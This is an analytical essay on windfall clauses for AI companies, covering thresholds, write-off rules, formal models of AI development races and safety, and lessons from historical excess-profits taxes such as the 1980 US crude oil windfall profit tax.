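American accounting rules generally require a company to deduct research spending in the year it occurs and to spread the cost of chips and buildings over the years it expects to use them. The 2020 proposal takes profit from a signatory's financial statements, so these rules would apply even where tax law is more generous. Since 2025, American tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once, but this would not lower what a signatory owes under the clause.

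Suppose a company above the threshold buys $100 of chips and writes them off evenly over five years. Discounted at 10% a year, its five deductions of $20 are worth about $76 today. If the chips bring in the same amount each year, they would have to return about 12.3% a year, instead of 10%, to be worth buying. The deductions on a $100 building written off over 30 years are worth even less, about $31 today.

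A yearly allowance can close this gap. Adam (2018), of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, points out that a yearly deduction for the normal return has the same present value as deducting the whole cost at the start. If the company can also deduct 10% of the chips' cost that it has not yet written off each year, its deductions become $30, $28, $26, $24 and $22, which together are worth $100 today.

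The company could also rent its chips from an owner who has not signed a clause. It would deduct the rent each year, including the part that gives the owner a normal return. A clause without an allowance would therefore discourage signatories from owning chips more than from using them.

Deducting research spending immediately is ideal if the company is already above the threshold and useless if it is not. Suppose a company below the threshold spends $100 on research that pays off in five years. Without a clause, the research has to bring in $161 to give investors 10% a year. If the company is above the threshold by then and owes 20% of what the research brings in, the research has to bring in $201, a return of 15% a year before the company pays what it owes. Slower write-offs would help this company because some of its deductions would fall in years when they reduce what it owes.

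Letting such a company carry its losses forward would only partly solve this. A company that earns a modest profit has no loss to carry forward, yet its research spending still saves it nothing under the clause. To fix this, the clause would have to let the company carry forward the whole gap between its profit and the threshold.

This can be expensive for the distributor. The company in the first section's example earned $200 billion, $300 billion and $400 billion, and owed $30 billion under a fixed threshold of $275 billion. If it could carry forward its $75 billion shortfall from year 1 at 10% a year, that would offset all of its earnings above the threshold in year 2 and about half of them in year 3. It would owe nothing until year 3, and then about $12 billion. Drafters could make up the difference by lowering the threshold, and the carry-forward would give them less reason to fear the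 effect on investment.

### Small chances of enormous returns

Carrying deductions forward helps only companies that eventually reach the threshold. Many AI investments are likely to fail, and investors make them for the returns on the few that succeed.

A $100 investment might have a one-in-ten chance of paying back $1,100 a year later and a nine-in-ten chance of paying nothing. On average it pays back $110, a return of 10%, so investors expect no rent. Yet a company that succeeds reports a profit of $1,000 on $100. Korinek and Lockwood warn that high returns like this may be compensation for risk. If the company owes 20% of its profit, it keeps $900 of the $1,100, and the average payback falls to $90, so investors expect to lose 10%.

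To restore the 10% return, the distributor would have to pay $20 towards every such investment, including those that fail, and then collect 20% of whatever comes back. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses alike is difficult to implement even in a tax system. Nobody has proposed a windfall clause that covers part of a company's losses.

A high threshold avoids the problem only if the outcomes above it contribute little to the average. Suppose a $100 investment has an 80% chance of paying nothing, a 19% chance of paying $300 and a 1% chance of paying $5,300. The average is again $110. A 20% charge on everything above $1,000 has only a 1% chance of applying, but it reduces the average to $101.40 and the expected return from 10% to 1.4%.

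A very unlikely profit can still account for much of a company's present value if it is large enough. This weakens the main reply of O'Keefe and colleagues to the concern that a windfall clause would discourage innovation, which is that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up little of a company's present value. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a formal model of companies competing to develop AI, makes the same inference.

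The inference is sound for a big company with other business. In the 2060 example from the 2020 proposal, a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year forever is worth about $11 billion in 2019, discounted at 10% a year. That is about 1% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. A start-up that exists to pursue this chance may have little else of value, so its investors would care a great deal about what happens to profits above the threshold.

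### Kinks, splits and the timing of profit

The 2020 schedule avoids notches, but managers still have more reason to hide profit above a kink than below it. Hiding $1 billion of profit saves a company $10 million if its profits are just below 1% of GWP and $200 million if they are just above it.

Economic theory predicts that some companies will stop increasing their profits at a threshold above which their owners keep less of each extra dollar. Suppose earning another dollar costs the owners 90 cents in effort or other expenses they cannot deduct. They will earn it if they keep 99 cents of it, but not if they keep only 80.

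A notch discourages investment more close to the threshold. The company in the first section, which owed 20% of its whole profit, had to earn 25% more than the threshold to make up for crossing it. At a 50% rate, it would have to earn twice the threshold. A company just below a notch may turn down a very good project because the project would push its profit over the threshold, but not far enough to make up for the payment.

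Fixed thresholds also reward companies for splitting up. With a $275 billion threshold and a 20% rate, a company that earns $500 billion owes $45 billion, but two companies that earn $250 billion each owe nothing. Hebous and colleagues list splitting among the ways to avoid an excess-profits tax, along with moving headquarters abroad and merging with companies that lose money.

The 2020 proposal counts the profits of subsidiaries, but a signatory could spin off part of its business to its shareholders as an independent company. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind the new company and make both companies share one threshold. A capital-based threshold gives a signatory less reason to split, because each company's allowance depends on its own assets.

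Managers can also gain by moving profit between years. With the same threshold and rate, a company that earns $200 billion one year and $400 billion the next owes a total of $25 billion, while one that earns $300 billion in both years owes a total of $10 billion. If the clause applied to average profit over the two years, both would owe a total of $10 billion.

Averaging reduces what a company owes when its profits grow quickly. Over the three years of the worked example, the company earns $900 billion against thresholds totaling $825 billion, so it would owe $15 billion instead of $30 billion. Averaging works like carrying forward, without interest, the amount by which profits fell short of the threshold in earlier years, so it also gives a growing company some credit for its early research. Without averaging or a carry-forward, a company about to cross the threshold would benefit from recording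 sales early and delaying research until the following year.

### Other replies on innovation

O'Keefe and colleagues also expect their 50% limit on marginal rates to leave companies a reason to invest even when their profits are enormous. But the effect of a rate depends on when a company can deduct its costs. At a 50% rate, a company that would otherwise need a 10% return to invest still needs 10% if it deducts its costs immediately, but needs 20% if it deducts them only when the return arrives.

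They also argue that a company will sign only if goodwill and the other benefits outweigh any loss of incentive. These benefits may explain why a company signs, but they do not make its next project more attractive. The company has the goodwill whether or not it builds another data centre, and it owes more only if it builds one that pays off.

They also reply that companies can have too much incentive to innovate when the public bears some of the harm. This is right in principle, but a charge on profit falls as heavily on harmless projects as on harmful ones. They add that the public has subsidised AI by funding basic research and the training of engineers, and may reasonably recover some of that money even if innovation slows a little. That is an argument about fairness, and in making it they concede that the clause might slow innovation.

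Finally, they expect that a company earning more than 1% of GWP could still make very large investments. In the simple theory, the company's own cash does not affect how much it invests, because it can raise money for any project that returns more than investors require. In practice, outsiders may find it hard to judge a project, so a company may depend on its own profits to fund it. A charge could then reduce investment even if it fell only on rent.

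### Investors who can choose a company that has not signed

A charge that falls only on rent can still influence which company gets a project. Devereux distinguishes between deciding how much to invest and choosing between two alternatives, such as two countries for a new factory. A tax on rent does not affect the decision about how much to invest, but it can distort the choice between countries if their rates differ. Investors and founders face a similar choice between a company that has signed a windfall clause and one that has not.

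Suppose a project costs $100 and returns $150 a year later. At a company that has not signed a windfall clause, the founders give their investors $110 and keep $40. At a signatory that owes 20% of its rent, the founders pay $8 of that $40 to the distributor and keep $32. The investors earn 10% either way, so the signatory can still raise the money. But because the founders bear the charge, they may prefer to start a company that never signs, and researchers who expect a share of the rent could make the same choice. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a less public-spirited company would then be more likely to win the race to advanced AI.

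The proposal to let a signatory pay in shares does protect investment once the distributor owns the shares. If the distributor owns 20% of the company and the company spends $100 on a project instead of paying it out as dividends, the distributor gives up $20 and the other shareholders give up $80. When the project pays back $110, the distributor's part is worth $22 and the other shareholders' part is worth $88. The other shareholders earn 10%, just as they would if the company owed cash and deducted the project's cost immediately. Paying in shares also avoids the need to agree on rules for write-offs.

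Korinek and Lockwood list windfall clauses among the equity-based ways to share the gains from AI, which they say avoid the harm to investment caused by taxing normal returns. Their claim fits a clause that transfers shares at the outset much better than one that takes part of a company's yearly profit. If the distributor receives its 20% only when the company crosses the threshold, the other shareholders pay the full $100 beforehand and keep $88 of the $110 afterwards.

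O'Keefe and colleagues propose shares with a prior claim on the windfall. New investors could still buy these shares, though the company might have to amend its charter first. An investor who pays $100 for a claim on the first $110 of the windfall earns 10%, however much the distributor receives.

For a risky company, a claim on $110 for every $100 invested is too small. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of success, investors need a claim on $1,100 for every $100 they put in. A company that raises a lot of money on these terms may have little left for the distributor even if it succeeds. If the clause limits investors to a lower multiple, they have a reason to choose a competitor that has not signed. The drafters would therefore have to estimate the chance of success in advance, because they could not tell from the company's later profits how much was a reward for risk.

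## What formal models of AI competition and public finance imply

A company that fears losing to a competitor may cut back on safety. Several researchers have modeled how sharing the winnings could ease that pressure, since the loser would still receive a share. Adding a threshold to these models takes only a little algebra, although nobody designed them for choosing one.

### Sharing the prize in a race that rewards recklessness

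*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the rivalry between teams. At e = 0.8, a loser gets a fifth of what the winner gets.

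When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ, and the level of rivalry, e. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then expects about s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e) × s from losing. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ / e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With a lead of 0.2 and a rivalry of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, leaving a 75% chance of disaster.

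Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack add a clause to this race in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. All the companies care about these causes to some extent, and value a donated dollar at 1 − e_wc of a dollar in their own hands. The clause then multiplies the rivalry e by:

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc)

Suppose the winner gives away half the prize (τ = 0.5) and the companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents (e_wc = 0.4). The factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the rivalry falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The prize is now worth only 0.8 to the leader, but the leader has a 40% chance of winning it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.32. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.16.

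All of this depends on companies caring where the money goes. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to them, e_wc and the factor are both 1, and the clause has no effect on safety because it shrinks the value of winning and the value of losing in the same proportion. Giving signatories some say over the recipients might therefore make the clause more effective.

The effect on safety is also small unless τ is large. Under the 2020 schedule, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product (GWP) owes about a tenth of those profits. Setting τ to 0.1 in the example raises the leader's safety level only from 0.25 to 0.27.

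### When signing pays

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each company compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. Which race a company prefers depends on whether the companies already know who is ahead.

If companies sign early, before anyone knows their capabilities, a pledge of the whole prize guarantees complete safety, because nobody gains from overtaking. Joining is worthwhile for a company if it values a donated dollar at least as much as the payoff it expects from the race without a clause. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies have a rivalry of 0.5, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice the speed a company gains by dropping all precautions. Each expects a payoff of 0.58, so a donated dollar must be worth at least 58 cents to it. With five companies, the race is more dangerous,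 the expected payoff falls to 0.33, and 33 cents is enough.

A partial pledge can be less attractive than a complete one. If the two companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents, the same formulas give each an expected payoff of 0.578 without a clause, 0.575 if the winner gives away 20% or 50% of the prize, and 0.600 if it gives away everything. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that reducing the share may not make a clause more acceptable.

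If the companies sign late, when they know who is ahead, the leader decides the matter, since the losers gain from any clause that the leader accepts. Writing s for the leader's safety level without a clause, the leader gains if τ lies between these limits:

(2e_wc − 1) / e_wc² ≤ τ ≤ (1 − s) / e_wc

In the example with a lead of 0.2, any share satisfies both. The leader would do best with the smallest share that makes the race completely safe, 83%, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.67. But a leader so far ahead that it can already choose complete safety gains nothing from a clause, so the company most likely to owe the money may be the least willing to sign.

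Bova and colleagues conclude that a promise made before anyone wins is credible, because companies would usually still prefer having the clause to having none after learning who is ahead. Once a company has won, the disaster has either happened or not, and the winner would be better off keeping everything, as Leike worried. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays anyway.

### What a threshold does to this result

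The clause in this model has a share but no threshold. Bova and colleagues assume that whoever wins the race triggers the clause. They argue that this assumption loses nothing, even if a windfall is unlikely, as long as no company can earn one without risking disaster. But if the threshold is high, companies can risk disaster for a prize too small to trigger the clause.

Suppose the winner is equally likely to earn $300 billion or $1.7 trillion a year and owes half of everything above a threshold. GWP is $110 trillion, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. The companies choose their safety levels before they know the size of the prize, so their choices depend on the share of the expected prize that the winner would owe.

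| Threshold | Part of expected profit owed | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.40 |
| $275bn (0.25% of GWP) | 36% | 0.34 |
| $1.1tn (1% of GWP) | 15% | 0.28 |
| $1.7tn or more | 0% | 0.25 |

A threshold of 1% of GWP removes more than four-fifths of the improvement in safety. Raising the rate can't make up for this, since even a 100% rate above that threshold would bring the safety level to only 0.31. If the companies knew in advance that the prize would be $300 billion, the clause would have no effect.

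The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Nobody has measured e or e_wc for a real company, and the model has only one winner and one round of decisions. Bova and colleagues list multiple winners, renegotiation and the brackets of the 2020 proposal as topics for future work.

### A race that the size of the catastrophe does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, studies the moment of deployment instead. Two identical players, which could be states or companies, are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and is then worth V, of which the player that deployed first keeps 1 − S and the other gets S. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

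leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe does the same damage, D, to both players, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player deploys as soon as V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is safe with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys once the AI is worth $125 billion, even though each player then expects to lose $200 billion. The leader would not expect a profit until the AI was worth $375 billion, and the two players together would not expect a net gain until it was worth $625 billion. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

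Sharing the prize raises the value at which somebody deploys. If the follower gets 10%, it rises from $125 billion to $156 billion, and at 25% it is $250 billion. At an equal split there is no advantage in being first, so no value of V is high enough to make a player rush. Tan shows that deployment waits until the socially best point when the follower's share is:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

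In the example this share is 40%. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, separately derives the condition under which the suicide region disappears, and it gives the same share. A catastrophe ten times as costly would raise the share to 49%.

Tan presents a windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but S goes to the rival, whereas a windfall clause normally pays the public. A dollar paid to the rival narrows the gap between leading and following by two dollars, while a dollar paid to a fund that the rival does not care about narrows it by one. The fund would therefore have to receive 80% of the prize to delay deployment as long as a 40% share for the rival does. Even then, the leader would deploy at an expected loss, because paying the fund also makes success less valuable to the leader.

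A threshold weakens the mechanism further. If the follower gets 40% of the AI's value above $50 billion, the first developer deploys when the AI is worth $425 billion, rather than $625 billion without a threshold. If sharing starts anywhere above $125 billion, someone deploys before the AI's value reaches the threshold, and the clause does nothing to slow the race. The model overstates this effect because Tan treats the AI's value at deployment as final. If it could still grow, the follower's claim on later gains would be worth something from the start.

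The cancellation rests on the strong assumption that a player who holds back cannot prevent the catastrophe because the rival deploys anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies speed up, slow down or pause while watching each other. They compare two outcomes, racing and restraint, and find that only racing is possible when the risk is low, both are possible at intermediate risk, and only restraint is possible when the risk is high. A delay before each company sees what the other has built makes restraint harder to sustain. When rivals can observe and respond to each other's restraint, the size of the catastrophe affects whether they race, and safety depends less on a windfall clause.

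Kapelko also objects that prize-sharing requires someone with the power to make the winner pay, and that no such authority exists worldwide.

### A threshold that separates winners from losers

These examples favour a threshold of zero. Other models give a reason to set a positive threshold, at about what a losing company would still earn.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they avoid a catastrophe, each has a business worth the same amount, and one also wins a prize worth three times that amount. If they race, they go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If being early mattered half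 as much for winning the prize, the race would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

Gan does not model a windfall clause, but the equations imply that taking two-thirds of the prize and nothing from the ordinary businesses would have the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. A clause could do this with a threshold of 1 and a rate of two-thirds. The winner would keep 2 instead of 4, and each loser would still have 1. With the same rate and no threshold, the winner would keep 1.33 and each loser 0.33. Winning would still be worth four times as much as losing, so nobody would slow down. With a threshold of 4, the clause would never apply.

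This differs from the earlier result because the companies in Gan's model put no value on what the clause pays for. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the other figures are only illustrative. They can help a drafter think about the threshold, which should exempt what a company earns without winning and capture what it earns by winning, but the dollar amount that would separate the two is unknown.

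In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each stop developing and keep earning from what they have built. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profit from another step, with the rival standing still, no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. Taking a flat share of all profit leaves that percentage gain unchanged, but taking a share only of profit above a threshold lowers it.

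Suppose another step would raise profit by 10% but has an 8% chance of ending all profit. Without a clause, the step raises profit by about 1% on average, so the company takes it. With a 20% marginal rate above a threshold, a company exactly at the threshold would keep only 8% more, too little to make up for the risk, so it would stop. A company at ten times the threshold would keep 9.8% more and would still take the step. The same kink that discourages investment within one company also discourages dangerous steps, but mainly near the threshold. A clause meant to slow development at a particular stage would need its threshold, or a further bracket, close to the profits expected at that stage.

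### When AI earns enough to fund a broad transfer

A threshold can also follow from what the money is for. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks how productive AI must become before governments could fund annual payments of $12,000 to every American adult, which would cost about 11% of gross domestic product (GDP).

The economy in this model consists of many tasks, 42% of which machines can do. AI makes machines more productive at those tasks but does not expand the set of tasks they can do. Greater productivity raises the share of national income that goes to the owners of machines and software. Nayebi deducts 60% of that income for operating and compliance costs and assumes that the government captures 14.5% of the rest, a share based on the effective federal tax rate on company profits.

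The productivity figures in the table are relative to today's automation. The last column shows how much AI capital would have to earn, before costs, to yield the required revenue.

| Transfer | Public share of AI profits | AI productivity needed | AI capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% of GDP |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% of GDP |
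| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% of GDP |

The figure of 5.6 cannot be right, because it would require AI capital to earn 190% of GDP. At today's public share and the assumed costs, the government would collect only 5.8% of GDP even if AI capital earned the whole national income. Even if dropping the fixed list of tasks let capital's share of income approach 100%, as Growiec and colleagues expect, no level of productivity would fund the 11% transfer without a larger public share or lower costs.

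Nayebi varies the costs, which moves the 5.6 to between 4.8 and 7.6, but the result is most sensitive to how productivity enters the equations. In Nayebi's equations, doubling AI's productivity has the same effect as doubling the share of tasks that machines can do. At 2.4 times today's productivity, the equations treat machines as doing all the tasks, even though people still do 58% of them. The more usual approach is to treat better AI as equivalent to more machines. Since the model makes it hard to replace one task with another, the tasks left to people would become the bottleneck, and the owners of machines would receive a smaller share of income as AI improved. Nayebi rejects this approach because it would make capability look less important. Under it, better AI would make the transfer harder to fund as a share of GDP, and there would be no productivity threshold to cross.

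The main policy lesson is more robust, because revenue depends on the public share in both versions. Nayebi finds that raising that share from 14.5% to a third has a much larger effect per percentage point than raising it further.

A windfall clause would be one way to fund the transfer, but its threshold applies to each company, while the funding condition applies to the whole economy. In the easiest case in the table, AI capital earns 38% of American GDP, or about 15% after costs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so those net earnings are about 3.8% of GWP. If four companies shared them equally, each would earn 0.95% of GWP. Under the 2020 schedule, they would together owe about 0.14% of American GDP, compared with the 5% that the transfer costs. A 20% rate starting at 0.25% of GWP would raise about 2.2% of American GDP, and only if all the money stayed in the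 United States.

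## Baselines in excess-profits taxes and in bills on AI companies

Governments were choosing baselines long before anyone proposed a windfall clause, because taxing unusually high profits requires defining a normal level. Several of these taxes lasted long enough to show when a baseline starts to affect what companies owe.

| Tax | What a company owed |
|---|---|
| United States, 1917 | 20% to 60% of profit above $3,000 plus 7% to 9% of invested capital |
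| Australia, petroleum, since the 1980s | 40% of a project's income after all past costs, with a yearly uplift on costs not yet recovered |
| United States, 1940 | 25% to 50% (later up to 95%) of profit above either 95% of average profit in 1936–39 or 8% of invested capital |
| European Union, energy, 2022 | At least 33% of profit above 120% of the 2018–21 average |
| United States, crude oil, 1980 | Up to 70% of the amount by which the oil price exceeded a base price |
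| Britain, privatised utilities, 1997 | 23% of (9 × average yearly profit − the price at privatisation) |
| Britain, oil and gas, 2022 | 25% (later 35%, then 38%) of all profit, with extra relief for investment |
| OECD's Pillar One, not in force | Tax on 25% of profit above 10% of sales, moved to the countries where customers are |

### A return on capital

The American excess-profits tax of 1917 applied to any company that earned much more than an ordinary return, whatever its size. The rate rose with the ratio of profit to capital, reaching 60% on profit above 33% of capital. A company with $10 million of capital, an exemption of 8% of capital and a profit of $4 million owed about $1.2 million. The tax raised about $1.6 billion on 1917 profits and, together with a new war-profits tax, about $2.5 billion on 1918 profits. Its effect on investment is hard to separate from the war's, because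 government orders and shortages decided much of what companies built.

Carter Glass, the US Treasury secretary, complained in 1919 that the excess-profits tax encouraged wasteful spending and rewarded overcapitalisation, since a company that reported more capital paid less. Congress abolished the tax from the start of 1922.

The baseline in Australia's petroleum resource rent tax is effectively the uplift rate, the rate at which a project's unrecovered costs grow each year. The tax office keeps a running account of these costs, and the company owes nothing until the project's receipts have covered them all. The tax therefore begins only when the project has earned a return equal to the uplift rate, and nobody has to value the company's capital.

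Australia's petroleum resource rent tax lets companies carry forward unrecovered costs with interest. For most spending the interest rate is the long-term bond rate plus five percentage points, but for exploration it was the bond rate plus 15 points until a reform in 2019. With a bond rate of 4%, $10 billion of unrecovered costs grows to about $24 billion in ten years at the lower rate and $57 billion at the higher one. In 2023 the Australian government said that most of its liquefied natural gas projects would not pay significant amounts of the tax until the 2030s. It then limited their deductions to 90% of their income so that some tax would fall due sooner. A windfall clause that let AI companies carry forward their research spending could also delay payments if the drafters set the interest rate too high.

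### Past profits

In 1940 Congress let companies choose between two baselines for the excess-profits tax, and each company took the one that exempted more. The rate rose to a flat 90% in 1942, with part of the tax refundable after the war, and to 95% for 1944. Congress capped a company's combined income and excess-profits taxes at 80% of its income. The tax raised more than $10 billion a year at its peak, and Congress ended it after 1945.

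A company that had been small or unprofitable in the late 1930s had a low past-profits baseline. In 1941 Congress let companies whose earnings had risen during the base years use a higher figure, and let others argue that their base years had been abnormal. These rules made the tax fairer to growing companies but replaced a simple average with an estimate of what a company might normally have earned.

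The European Union again used past profits as a baseline in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Its levy covered oil, gas, coal and refining companies and applied to profits in 2022, 2023 or both. The European Commission expected it to raise about €25 billion. The threshold was 20% above a company's average profit over four base years, including 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil. A company that lost €6 billion in 2020 but earned €5 billion in each of the other three years would have had an average of €2.25 billion and a threshold of €2.7 billion. Without the pandemic year, its threshold would have been €6 billion.

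If a company's average profit was negative, the EU rules treated it as zero. A company that had only ever lost money would therefore owe a third of its first euro of profit. That is the opposite of what a windfall clause should do, and several AI companies have such a history of losses.

In August 2023, Italy's government suddenly announced a 40% tax on the extra profit that banks were making from higher interest rates. Investors sold bank shares, which had lost about €10 billion in value by the next day, and the government capped the tax at 0.1% of a bank's assets.

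### One company under both baselines

A hypothetical company earns $10 billion on $20 billion of capital, after averaging $2 billion a year in the base period. It then raises another $100 billion and builds data centres that return 8%, which adds $8 billion to its profit. Much later, the government or the drafters update the base period, which raises the company's average profit to $18 billion. The table shows how much profit would be subject to the charge under each baseline.

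| Stage | Profit | Above 95% of past average | Above 120% of past average | Above 8% of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing fast, with little capital | $10bn | $8.1bn | $7.6bn | $8.4bn |
| After building the data centres | $18bn | $16.1bn | $15.6bn | $8.4bn |
| Same profit, with a new base period | $18bn | $0.9bn | $0 | $8.4bn |

The choice of baseline hardly matters while the company is growing fast on little capital. Building the data centres, which earn only a normal return, roughly doubles its exposure under a past-profits baseline but doesn't change it under the capital baseline. Once the base period moves, the past-profits baseline exempts nearly all of its profit, even though the company still earns $8.4 billion a year more than a normal return.

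In 1940, Congress let companies choose past profits or capital as their baseline. Given that choice, this company would use its past profits in the first and third stages and its capital in the second. Established companies could protect the profits they already made, and capital-heavy companies could protect new investment, but a young company with few assets had little protection under either baseline. In 1942, Congress cut the exempt return on capital above $200 million to 5%. At that rate, the data centres would have added $3 billion to the company's exposure.

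### A price

The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes how the American oil tax of 1980 came out of a bargain over price controls. The federal government had limited the price of domestic oil since 1971, and by 1979 producers were selling oil from older wells for about $6 a barrel while the world price was about $24. President Carter wanted to lift the controls. Congress feared that producers would then collect an enormous gain on oil they had already found and were willing to sell for less, so it taxed part of the price increase.

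For each barrel, the producer owed:

tax = rate × (selling price − base price − an adjustment for state taxes)

The base price started near the old controlled price and rose with inflation. The rate was 70% for large companies selling oil from older fields, where a higher price would add little production. The rate for newly discovered oil was 30% at first and later 22.5%. The tax could not exceed 90% of the profit on a barrel, but did not otherwise depend on profit.

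In 1980 the average base price for oil from older fields was $12.81 a barrel, and the world price averaged $32.37. Before the adjustment for state taxes, a large company owed $13.69 a barrel in tax. By the spring of 1988, inflation had raised the base price to $19.54, but the world price that year averaged only $13.25, so nobody owed any tax. Even if the base price had stayed at $12.81, the tax would have been only about 31 cents a barrel.

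| Fiscal year | Forecast | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $21.0bn | $16.9bn |
| 1983 | $35.1bn | $15.7bn |
| 1985 | $39.5bn | $5.1bn |
| 1987 | $52.5bn | $0.02bn |
| 1980–90 in total | $393bn | $80bn |

Forecasters had expected oil prices to rise steadily, and their estimates stayed too high even after prices began to fall. The IRS cited a projection that the tax would bring in another $19.8 billion in net revenue from 1984 to 1989. According to Congressional Research Service figures, it brought in about half that.

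Because companies could deduct the oil tax from their taxable income, a dollar of it usually reduced their income tax by 46 cents. After this and some smaller adjustments, the government gained only about $38 billion, compared with a forecast net gain of $223 billion. Congress had planned to phase the tax out once it had raised $227.3 billion, or from 1991 if it had not done so by then. A windfall clause could have a similar limit on total payments, though the oil tax raised far too little to reach its limit.

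The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced American oil production between 1980 and 1986 by 320 million to 1,269 million barrels, or 1.2% to 4.8%. (Its summary puts the upper figure at 8.0%, but the yearly estimates do not support this.) It calculated these figures by multiplying the fall in the price producers received by an assumed response, which varies fourfold. A Department of Energy analysis, *The Windfall Profit Tax*, also concluded that the tax deterred investment and argued for repeal. But producers paying the tax on uncontrolled oil still had more reason to drill than they had under price controls. Whether the policy discouraged investment therefore depends on whether one compares it with a free market or with the earlier price controls.

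Congress repealed the crude oil windfall profit tax in August 1988. By then it was raising almost no revenue, but about a million people and institutions with a stake in American oil still had to deal with its rules.

Mongolia's experience suggests more directly that a price baseline can hold back a project. In 2006, Mongolia imposed a 68% tax on copper and gold sales above set prices. Foreign mining companies wanted the tax gone before they committed to large mines. Parliament voted to repeal it in August 2009, and less than two months later the government signed the investment agreement for Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit.

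### A past valuation

In 1997, Britain's Labour government introduced a one-time levy on companies that its Conservative predecessors had privatised, mostly electricity, water and gas companies. It argued that the state had sold them too cheaply. For each company, it took the average yearly profit in the first four years after the sale, multiplied it by nine to estimate what the company had been worth, and subtracted the sale price. The company owed 23% of the difference. A company that sold for £1 billion and then earned an average of £200 million a year had an estimated worth of £1.8 billion and owed £184 million. The levy raised about £5.2 billion in two instalments, close to what the government had planned.

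Although the formula compares two valuations, it is a profits tax in disguise. Writing P for total profit over the four years and F for the sale price, it becomes:

0.23 × (9 × P / 4 − F) = 0.5175 × (P − 4F / 9)

The company therefore owed about 52% of its profit above a return of 11.1% a year on the sale price. The US Supreme Court used this algebra in 2013 when it let an American owner of a British utility credit the levy against its US taxes. A clause that estimates a company's value as a fixed multiple of its profit also amounts to a charge on profit above a set return, but a clause that uses the market price of the shares does not.

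Because the levy applied to profits that had already been earned, its revenue was predictable and it could not change the investments that had produced those profits. It could affect later investment only by making people expect another levy.

### Relief for investment and profit margins

Britain's energy profits levy, introduced in May 2022, had no baseline. It added 25 percentage points to the tax on all profits from British oil and gas production, bringing the total to 65%. To protect investment, the government allowed extra deductions, so a company with enough profit could save up to £91.25 in tax for every £100 it invested. A project that cost £100 and paid back only £27.50 a year later could then leave the company with about £9.63 after tax, a 10% return on its net cost of £8.75. The relief more than offset the tax's effect on investment and could make wasteful projects profitable.

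The government raised the levy to 35% in 2023 and kept the relief at about the same value. In November 2024 it raised the levy to 38% and abolished most of the extra relief. It also postponed the levy's end date three times, from December 2025 to March 2030. An oil company that planned a field in 2022 could not have relied on either the rate or the relief. A contract with fixed terms would be more predictable for investors, even at a fairly high rate.

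The OECD's Pillar One plan uses a profit margin as the baseline. It would apply to multinational companies with sales above €20 billion and profits above 10% of sales. A quarter of the profit above that margin would become taxable in the countries where their customers live. A company with €30 billion of profit on €100 billion of sales would have €5 billion reassigned, but one with the same profit on €300 billion of sales would have none. A margin exempts more profit as sales grow, whether or not the company needed more capital to make those sales.

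The OECD estimated that the plan would reassign about $200 billion of profit and raise $17 billion to $32 billion in extra tax each year. The OECD published a draft treaty in 2023, but it cannot take effect without the United States, which withdrew its support in January 2025.

In *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*, Hebous expects that companies could avoid any single country's excess-profits tax by booking their profits elsewhere. Pillar One is one answer to this problem. Hebous and colleagues estimate that a 10% tax on multinationals' worldwide excess profits, divided among countries according to sales, would raise global corporate income tax revenue by 16%. A windfall clause that counts a whole group's profit avoids the profit-shifting problem without a treaty, but only for companies that sign the clause.

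### How far the lessons of oil and utilities apply to AI

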